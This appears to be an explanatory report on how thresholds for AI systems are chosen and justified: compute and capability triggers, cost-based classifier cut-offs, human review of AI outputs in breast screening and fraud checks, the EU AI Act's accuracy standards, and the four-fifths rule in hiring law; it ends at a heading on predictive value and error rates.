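# Risk thresholds for AI systems: how cut-offs on error rates, scale and training compute are chosen and justified

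## What a risk threshold is and what crossing it sets off

A threshold is a value that a government or a company fixes in advance and ties to a consequence. In AI governance, the value may be an error rate, a probability of serious harm, an amount of computing power, a company's revenue, or a model's capability. Once a system passes it, somebody has to tell a regulator, run more tests, add safeguards, or stop. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. Researchers surveyed 166 experts later that year for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), when it was still unclear which values were appropriate and how to set them. No single set of thresholds was generally accepted by the time *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) appeared.

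People often call any of these values a "risk threshold". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the term only for a limit on harm itself, defined by how likely and how bad an outcome may be. This narrower use avoids much confusion, because a compute threshold is not a limit on harm, even if it was set out of concern about harm.

### Four parts

Every threshold has four parts: what is measured, the cut-off value, the consequence of crossing it, and who checks. For the drink-drive limit in England and Wales, the thing measured is alcohol in the body and the cut-off is 80 milligrams in 100 millilitres of blood, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026). A driver above the limit faces prosecution and, in the great majority of cases, loses the right to drive. The police and the courts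 check whether a driver has crossed it.

Nobody can choose a cut-off sensibly without knowing what crossing it sets off. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women lined up by height and a person who has to mark where "tall" begins. The task has no right answer unless the person knows the purpose, such as reaching a shelf or playing professional basketball. Kolber, a law professor, thinks jurors are in much the same position when they must decide whether a reckless killing was manslaughter or murder without being told the sentence for each. Similarly, the cut-off for a model that is too capable to release without a test is different from the cut-off for one that is too capable to release at all.

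A threshold needs someone to check whether it has been crossed, which is easy to overlook. Scotland cut its drink-drive limit from 80 to 50 milligrams in 2014, and road accidents did not fall. James and Francesconi discuss why in *Stricter drink-drive limits, enforcement and high-risk offenders*, and stress enforcement. A study cited by the Department for Transport likewise found that a lower limit needs stronger policing.

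AI companies often judge for themselves whether their systems meet a risk threshold. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose what level of risk is acceptable, compare their own estimates with it, and are supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk (roughly, every risk of large-scale harm) falls within that level. They must commit to the criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen them just before a launch. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main reasons for having thresholds, since a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. They also note that a company that can no longer change its threshold has more reason to understate its risk estimate.

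### Risk, limits and triggers

Risk has a fairly settled technical meaning. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. EU product safety law, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in its glossary entry *Risk*, uses almost the same wording.

Neither definition explains how to combine likelihood and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people then equals the certain death of one person, because both come to one expected death, yet many people would accept one and refuse the other. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators who limit fatalities more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single figure, which lets them require a lower probability for a larger disaster. Some harms are hard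 to put into numbers at all. The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that these call for a qualitative judgement that is hard to fit into probability times severity. For example, there is no agreed unit for the severity of an unfair rejection by a hiring program.

A limit is a threshold that nobody may cross, or past which an activity must stop. A trigger is a threshold that, when crossed, starts closer scrutiny, such as a notification, a test or a review by a person. British drink-drive law has a limit at 80 milligrams and a trigger at 200. A driver who reaches 200 also becomes a "high-risk offender" and gets the licence back after the ban only if an individual examination satisfies the licensing agency that the driver is no longer a danger.

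The thresholds that lawmakers have set for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, are also triggers. A company may lawfully train a model above the EU's threshold, but it then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" of this kind. A risk threshold in their narrow sense, by contrast, normally works as a limit. They cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

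Under developers' own policies, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company may not go ahead until certain safeguards are in place. "Red lines" forbid going ahead even with safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces them to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than management.

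Mistaking a trigger for a limit does real harm because it leads people to assume that a model below a compute threshold is safe. Falling below the threshold means only that no test is automatically required, not that the model has passed one.

### Proxies and their errors

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Drink-drive law uses a chain of proxies to prevent crashes. Impaired driving makes crashes more likely, alcohol in the blood stands in for impairment, and a limit of 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath stands in for one of 80 milligrams in 100 millilitres of blood. Each step loses some information. Younger drivers are at particular risk of a collision whatever their reading, according to the evidence review that the Department for Transport relies on, so the same reading means more danger in a younger driver than in an older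 one.

AI risk is usually linked to training compute through capability, because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. But Koessler and colleagues stress that harm also depends on how many malicious people have access to a model, how able and willing they are to cause harm, and how well society has prepared. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Compute remains in use because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, whereas they need a model to test capability. Estimating risk is harder still, since it involves everything that might happen after release, for a technology with little accident history, and such estimates are still unreliable.

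The five kinds of threshold below differ mainly in where they sit along that trade.

| Thing measured | A real example | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Google's compatibility rules for Android phones: a fingerprint or face sensor must accept strangers less than 0.002% of the time | Limit: a worse sensor does not qualify as a biometric lock |
| Probability of harm | US aviation guidance: at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour | Limit: the design needs more safety measures |
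| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) | Trigger: the law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| Users or revenue | California's frontier AI law of 2025: a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | Trigger: the developer must publish a safety framework, among other duties |
| Capability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version: a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Limit until safeguards are in place |

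Unlike the other measures, revenue indicates very little about how dangerous a model is, and it is used mainly to spare small firms the cost of compliance.

Any threshold on a proxy will produce both false positives, which are harmless models it catches, and false negatives, which are dangerous models it misses. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes how a compute threshold may overwhelm evaluators with large models that have benign abilities, while smaller models with harmful abilities go unexamined. Better algorithms make false negatives more likely because they let developers build a dangerous system with less compute.

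These mistakes would remain even if every measurement were exact. A perfect breathalyser would still fail the occasional driver who is steady at 85 milligrams and pass a beginner who is unsteady at 45. Only a better proxy or a second look at the individual case would correct such mistakes.

A lower compute threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three places to set it. A threshold below the compute used to train the largest current models is the most cautious option, but it may burden harmless models needlessly. If the threshold is at that level, models may already have dangerous capabilities when they reach it. If it is higher, models may reach it with new abilities that nobody could predict.

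The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does, which depends on what crossing the line sets off. If crossing it means filling in a form and running some tests, a false positive wastes a little money, and it makes sense to set the line low. If crossing it means cancelling a product, a false positive is expensive. Using a cheap trigger set low, followed by a closer examination, can therefore work better than basing the whole decision on one line.

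### Why draw a sharp line through a gradual risk

The risk of driving rises steadily with the amount of alcohol in the driver's blood. Compared with a sober driver, someone with 20 to 50 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood is at least three times as likely to die in a crash. The risk is at least six times as high from 50 to 80 milligrams, and 11 times as high from 80 to 100. In one study, impairment began at 15. The US road safety agency NHTSA found that the risk was only about four times as high at the American limit of 0.08, which corresponds to 80 milligrams, but it counted crashes, not deaths. Neither set of figures shows a jump in risk at 80, so the law treats drivers at 79 and 81 quite differently even though the second is hardly more dangerous.

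Kolber calls such a law "bumpy" because a small change in the input sometimes has no effect on the outcome and sometimes has a dramatic one. Under a "smooth" law, the outcome changes gradually with the input. American accident law has become smoother. Under the old rule in many states, an injured person who was even slightly at fault could lose all compensation, but most states now reduce the payment in proportion to the fault. Smoothness is useful when nobody is sure where a line should go, because a small error in placing it then does only a little harm.

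The other alternative to a sharp line is a broad standard, such as "do not drive when unfit" or "take reasonable care before releasing a model". Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as the model of a rule, in which a stated fact leads to a definite legal result. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more afterwards because each person, and later each judge, has to work out what they require. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out cheaply what it demands.

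The argument that thresholds are predictable holds better for some measures than for others. A developer planning a training run has a good idea of how much compute it will use, whereas drivers in a pub cannot measure their own blood alcohol level.

Sharp thresholds also treat people equally, since two drivers with the same reading face the same law whoever stops them, and they are easier to enforce. According to the Department for Transport, courts in England and Wales convicted 96% of those prosecuted in 2023 for driving above the prescribed limit for drink or drugs, compared with 88% for other drink and drug driving offences. This is consistent with easier enforcement, but the cases differ in other ways, so the fixed limit may not explain the whole gap.

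A threshold can give arbitrary results for anyone close to it. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in 1928 in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman*, a case about a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages. The state charged 20 cents per $100 of debt, but only if the debt ran for five years or more. A gas company with $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds had to pay $37,610. It would have paid nothing on a 59-month loan of the same size. Five of the nine judges struck down the exemption for shorter loans.

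Justice Holmes wrote in dissent that "a line or point there must be" between night and day, or childhood and maturity, and that it will look arbitrary to anyone who ignores the need for it. He argued that courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Brandeis, also dissenting, listed laws that courts had upheld, including inspection rules for mines with six workers but not five and fire rules for hotels with 50 rooms but not 49.

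The majority did not object to drawing lines in general. It accepted that Kentucky could tax short loans proportionately less, which would have been a smoother tax, but it saw nothing in the length of a loan that justified exempting some borrowers completely. Together, the two opinions provide a usable test. A cut-off is open to serious objection if what it measures has too little to do with its purpose, or if the consequence of crossing it is out of proportion to the difference between the cases on either side. It is a much weaker objection that the cut-off could just as well have been slightly higher or lower.

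Lawmakers can make a cut-off less abrupt by setting several thresholds with increasingly serious consequences, as Britain does for drink-driving at 80 and 200 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Each threshold then needs its own justification, and some of the justifications are weak. The 200 figure is simply two and a half times the basic limit. If ministers lowered the basic limit to 50 and kept the multiple, the higher threshold would fall to 125 without any new evidence about high-risk offenders.

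People disagree about whether to lower the drink-drive limit in England and Wales, and much of the disagreement is about facts. The government's consultation, which closed in March 2026, proposed no preferred option. Estimates of the lives a 50-milligram limit would save range from about 25 a year to as many as 168 in the first year, while Scotland's cut brought no significant fall in casualties. Irving (2026), in *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*, expects rural pubs to suffer, but a Scottish study found no effect on the drinks trade.

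Better research could narrow all of these disagreements without settling where the threshold should be. British law already forbids people to perform certain aviation jobs with more than 20 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, a quarter of what it allows a driver in England. That gap reflects a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, from whom and for what purpose, rather than a difference in how alcohol affects the body. Experts whom the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together to discuss AI thresholds made the same point. They said that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide this value judgement. For any cut-off on an AI system, whether it concerns a face scanner's error rate or the size of a training run, it therefore helps to separate what evidence can settle from what someone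 has to choose.

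## Choosing a cut-off from error rates and the cost of each error

Many AI systems that assess people or transactions produce a score, such as the probability that a borrower will default, that a mammogram shows cancer, or that a payment is fraudulent. Someone then has to choose the score at which the system acts. Programmers can overlook this choice because common software sets a default cut-off. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a classifier that sorts cases into two groups uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless the programmer changes it. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this default as "most likely not optimal".

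A lower cut-off catches more of the cases sought but also flags more harmless ones, and a higher cut-off does the reverse. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, which he called a trade-off (Truth on the Market, 2025). Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content. It had also switched off some filters and added layers of review, so the figures do not isolate the effect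 of the higher cut-off.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the possible trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms for one system, with each point corresponding to one cut-off. The vertical axis gives the share of true cases that the system flags, called its sensitivity or detection rate. The horizontal axis gives the share of harmless cases that it flags, called the false positive rate. A cut-off so high that the system flags nothing sits in the bottom left corner, and one so low that it flags everything sits in the top right. Random guessing produces the diagonal between these corners, and a better system produces a curve that bends further towards the top left. Moving the cut-off only changes the system's position on its curve, so developers need a better system to reduce both kinds of error at once.

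*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for a Google system that reads mammograms. The system has a curve because its cut-off can be moved, while each human reader appears as a single point. To test the system in a screening programme, the researchers had to use one point on the curve, called the operating point.

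The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a system ranks cases, but even an excellent AUC does not determine which cut-off to use. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* puts the average for mammography systems at about 0.89. The range to expect in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital cannot rely on the average without testing the system on its own patients.

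### The rule that minimises expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, chooses whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a true one, C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false positive and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is at least as cheap when

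(1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub> ≤ p × C<sub>FN</sub>

Adding p × C<sub>FP</sub> to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule: flag the case when

p ≥ C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the system should flag anyone with at least a 10% chance of having the condition. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calculates a cut-off of 0.8 for the case where a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss. Equal costs give 0.5, so a programmer who keeps this software default treats both errors as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to. In the German loan data that scikit-learn uses as its example, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so a lender with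 those costs should refuse anyone with more than about a 17% chance of being a bad borrower.

The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about one in ten cases with a score of 0.1 should turn out to be true. Many systems' scores are not calibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that cut-offs derived from costs cannot guarantee error rates when a system is overconfident. Scores can be badly calibrated if a system is trained on equal numbers of true and harmless cases when true cases are rare in real life. If only 1% of real cases are true, a score of 0.9 from such a system corresponds to a real probability of about 0.08, which is below the cut-off of 0.1.

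Developers can calibrate the scores, or they can try many cut-offs on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total error cost, a method that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. This search works even with badly calibrated scores, but developers have to repeat it whenever the error costs or the base rate change. With calibrated scores they can calculate the new cut-off directly, an advantage that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) stresses.

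The other assumption, that somebody knows the costs, is harder to meet. A lender can count what it loses when borrowers default, but when it refuses a reliable borrower, much of the harm falls on that person and never appears in the lender's accounts. A lender that counts only its own lost interest will therefore refuse more people than one that also counts the harm to the reliable borrowers it refuses. In cancer screening, data cannot show how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. Even a cut-off that minimises total cost can produce very different error rates for different groups of people.

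The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio that an existing cut-off implies, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately. A hospital that recalls patients at a 2% chance of cancer in effect treats one missed cancer as equal to 49 false alarms. A platform that removes posts only at 90% confidence in effect treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as leaving up a post that breaks the rules. Doctors, patients or users may find it easier to say whether they accept such a ratio than to propose one themselves.

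### Why most flags can be wrong when the condition is rare

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a condition that 1% of them have. The test detects 90% of those with the condition and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It finds 90 of the 100 people who have the condition, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 who do not. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. If just 0.1% had the condition and the test's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

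Breast screening produces similar figures. In a study of German screening (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), about six women in every 1,000 had cancer. Of the women recalled for further tests, 14.9% had cancer when radiologists worked without AI, and 17.9% when at least one radiologist used AI.

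The same mistakes can look trivial or serious depending on the total they are divided by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of the posts the company removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that by mid-2026 about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct.

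A cut-off can be right even when a low share of its flags are correct, because the right choice depends on the cost of each error. The table below adds two invented cut-offs to the example of 10,000 people. It uses a cost of one unit for each false alarm and three alternative costs for each miss.

| Cut-off | True cases found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags correct | Total cost if a miss costs 9 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 200 |
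|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 41% | 369 | 1,599 | 6,099 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 585 | 995 | 2,495 |
| Low | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 1,998 | 2,080 | 2,380 |

The best cut-off is different for each weight given to a miss. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the high cut-off is best. Under the formula, a case should be flagged only if the probability that it is a true case is at least 10%. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one finds 20 more true cases but adds 396 false alarms, so fewer than 5% of the extra flags are correct. Although 15% of all flags at the middle cut-off are correct, that average includes the cases that the high cut-off already flags, and the 10% minimum applies to the least suspicious case flagged.

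The point on an ROC curve with the lowest expected cost is where the slope equals the number of harmless cases per true case, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss (C<sub>FP</sub> / C<sub>FN</sub>). With 99 harmless cases for each true one and a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 11. The curve is that steep near the bottom left, where the system flags few people. The best point moves further toward the bottom left if the condition is rarer, and back toward the upper right if a miss is worse.

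### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A system can decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it. If a false positive and a false negative each cost 1 and a review costs c, the system should refer every case whose probability of being positive lies between c and 1 − c. If a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake, that range is 0.2 to 0.8.

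When the two mistakes have different costs, the review band is not symmetric around p = 0.5. Suppose, for now, that a review costs C<sub>R</sub> and reviewers are always right. Clearing a case has an expected cost of p × C<sub>FN</sub>, so review is cheaper than clearing when p is above C<sub>R</sub> / C<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>, so review is cheaper than flagging when p is below 1 − C<sub>R</sub> / C<sub>FP</sub>. The system should refer cases where p is between these two limits.

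If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 9 and a review costs 0.3, the system should clear cases below about 3%, flag those above 70% and refer the rest for review. If a review costs 0.6, the review band shrinks to between 7% and 40%. At 0.9 the band closes at 10%, the single cut-off from before, and above 0.9 review is never worthwhile. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the same result for medical decisions, also assuming that reviewers make no errors.

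*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a case in which the band no longer exists: fraud checks on payments by AI agents, where the median payment is $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, having a person check a payment costs about 143 times the median payment. Running the fraud detector on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. Checking would start to pay for itself at a median payment of about five cents. Below that, it makes sense for a person to examine an agent once enough suspicion has built up, instead of examining each payment.

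Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for these in its rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth its cost only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c / L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs 2% of the loss and reviewers never err, people should check any output with less than a 98% chance of being right. If reviewers leave errors in 5% of the cases they check, the cut-off falls to 93%.

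Reviewers can even make results worse. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a system that predicts when the Columbia River is dangerously warm for salmon. On the days it referred to an expert, the system was already right about 93% of the time, so review raised accuracy only if the expert was right more often. The researchers set illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. At those costs, if reviewers are always right, a "safe" prediction is worth referring when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "warm" prediction when it has more than a 33% chance.

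They also compared two methods for choosing which predictions to refer. The more complex method ranked the system's likely errors slightly better (an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869) but cost more (0.567 units a day against 0.416). It had to estimate risks as small as 1% from about 1,200 past days, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simpler method. A method that ranks errors better can therefore still cost more if its risk estimates are unreliable near the cut-off.

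### Reviewers who defer, overrule or run out of time

Eisemann and colleagues' German breast screening study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, is one of the largest tests of a system with two cut-offs. The developers set the lower cut-off so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and the upper one so that it would flag the most suspicious 1.5%. The software left the rest unmarked. Radiologists still read every examination. With AI they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give. More than half of the extra cancers were at a very early stage, and some of these might never have caused harm.

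The radiologists may have partly deferred to the software. They spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 67 seconds on the others. This could be sensible, since the tagged images were easier, but Eisemann and colleagues accept that the tag may exploit automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. The radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. The developers tried to limit the bias for the most suspicious examinations by showing an alert only after a radiologist had called the images clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only longer follow-up will show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

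In the British study by Warren and colleagues, reviewers made the opposite mistake and overruled the AI when it was right. The researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second of the two usual readers with AI. Pairs of human readers then settled disagreements and, at one of the two centres, checked every recall. Before this review, the human reader and the AI together caught 32% of the cancers that had actually appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After the review, the figures were 9% and 6%. The reviewers overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer.

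The reviewers had reasons to distrust the AI. Their reviews also removed most of the false alarms, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%. The AI had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers with a known location. A more sensitive system can lose much of its benefit if the people who check it cannot tell when it is right.

Using AI also halved the number of first readings that people did, but it increased the number of cases for joint review by 53% overall and by 142% at one centre. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 40% if a joint review takes five times as long as a single reading.

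A cut-off will not work as intended if it sends reviewers more cases than they can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time available. If it does, reviewers have to hurry or leave cases unread. For example, when patent examiners get less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, which are weaker on average.

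When the number of reviewers is fixed, capacity can matter more than cost in setting the cut-off. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) looks for the rule that catches the most fraud within a fixed number of checks. A team that can check 200 payments a day would review the 200 most suspicious, even if a cut-off based on cost would flag 1,000. Yu and colleagues show that a team that wants to minimise cost should instead pick the cases where review is expected to save the most, so a large doubtful payment may come before a small one that is more likely to be fraudulent.

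*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates how overload affects fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through and the bank cannot reverse it. In one version of the simulation, 52% of alerts expired this way, so those transfers went ahead without review even though the system had followed its cut-off correctly. Matching analysts' shifts to the times when alerts arrived cut the share to 2% with no extra working hours.

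A fixed cut-off did better than a rule that took account of the queue, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers halved the team. Their model matches Brazil's published recovery figures for 2025 but relies on assumptions about how fraudsters behave, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Who supplies the number under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices or education, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but gives no number. Recital 74, in the law's preamble, adds that the level depends on the system's intended purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's requirements for such systems as deliberately open-ended, which leaves the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to judge the risk. The provider must state the level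 of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use (Article 13, quoted in Davenport, *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*).

European standards will supply more detail, and a provider that follows the official ones will be legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) orders these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, they may also set out ways to measure particular kinds of system against defined levels.

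The Commission also warns against confusing accuracy in the Act's sense, meaning how well a system does its job, with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. In the base-rate example, the test gives the right answer for 9,495 of the 10,000 people, or about 95%, while a useless test that flags nobody is right for 99% of them. If providers declared only statistical accuracy, the useless test would look better.

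The Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that the standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standards to ensure that whatever thresholds providers choose are demonstrably appropriate.

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), released for comment in May, likewise requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate draft on accuracy as containing requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so that draft is unlikely to set a single numerical cut-off.

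The standards are late. The Commission asked for all of them by August 2025, and that October CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. By July 2026 they had published the standard on quality management, but those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. If the final versions keep this approach, two companies could sell similar screening systems with different cut-offs and both comply, as long as each can justify its choice.

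## When error rates differ between groups of people

A cut-off chosen to minimise total cost doesn't account for who bears the errors. An employer may do best financially by accepting everyone who scores 70 or more on a test, even if that score excludes far more women than men. Discrimination law can then require the employer to justify the cut-off, change it or find another test.

### The four-fifths rule

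American employment law forbids treating applicants differently because of race or sex. It also forbids "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking requirement excludes more of one group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the company had required diplomas and test scores without showing that they predicted good work. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991.

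Groups of job applicants almost never succeed at exactly the same rate, so enforcers needed a way to pick out the gaps worth investigating. Four US federal agencies adopted one in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who succeed, as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate.

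Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women pass a test. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, which is below 0.8. Women would need a pass rate of at least 48% to reach 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 triggers scrutiny but does not prohibit the test, which the employer may keep by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

In *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), Dan Biddle, a specialist in employment testing, traces the 80% figure to a panel that California's fair employment agency assembled in 1971. Some members preferred 70% and others 90%, and they compromised on 80%.

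With few applicants, the result of applying the rule depends mostly on luck. If ten men and ten women apply and six men pass, the employer meets the four-fifths threshold if five women pass (a ratio of 0.83) but comes under suspicion if only four do (0.67). With groups of ten, even if every applicant had the same 50% chance of passing, one group's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that would almost never happen by chance.

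Large samples create the opposite problem. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women pass, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.96, well above the cut-off. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a large gap based on small numbers, and may act on a smaller one that is significant both statistically and in practice. Courts often ask whether a gap exceeds two or three standard deviations, a measure of how surprising it would be by chance.

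The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 99% of men and 97% of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, yet women fail three times as often. The rule is therefore better suited to jobs that most applicants do not get than to fraud checks or face searches, where the people harmed are the few the system flags.

### Enforcement and hiring-audit laws

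The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about employers, told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

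The statute remains in force, so rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications, let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age-discrimination claim together. Employers that cross the four-fifths line now face legal risk mainly from private lawsuits and state authorities.

New York City uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer using such software must commission an independent audit every year and publish each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio of 0.5 is lawful under the city's rule as long as the employer publishes it, although it could help a plaintiff suing under another law.

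*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found published audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

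Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, but set no numerical ratio. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The narrower replacement, due to start in January 2027, relies on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review.

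### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

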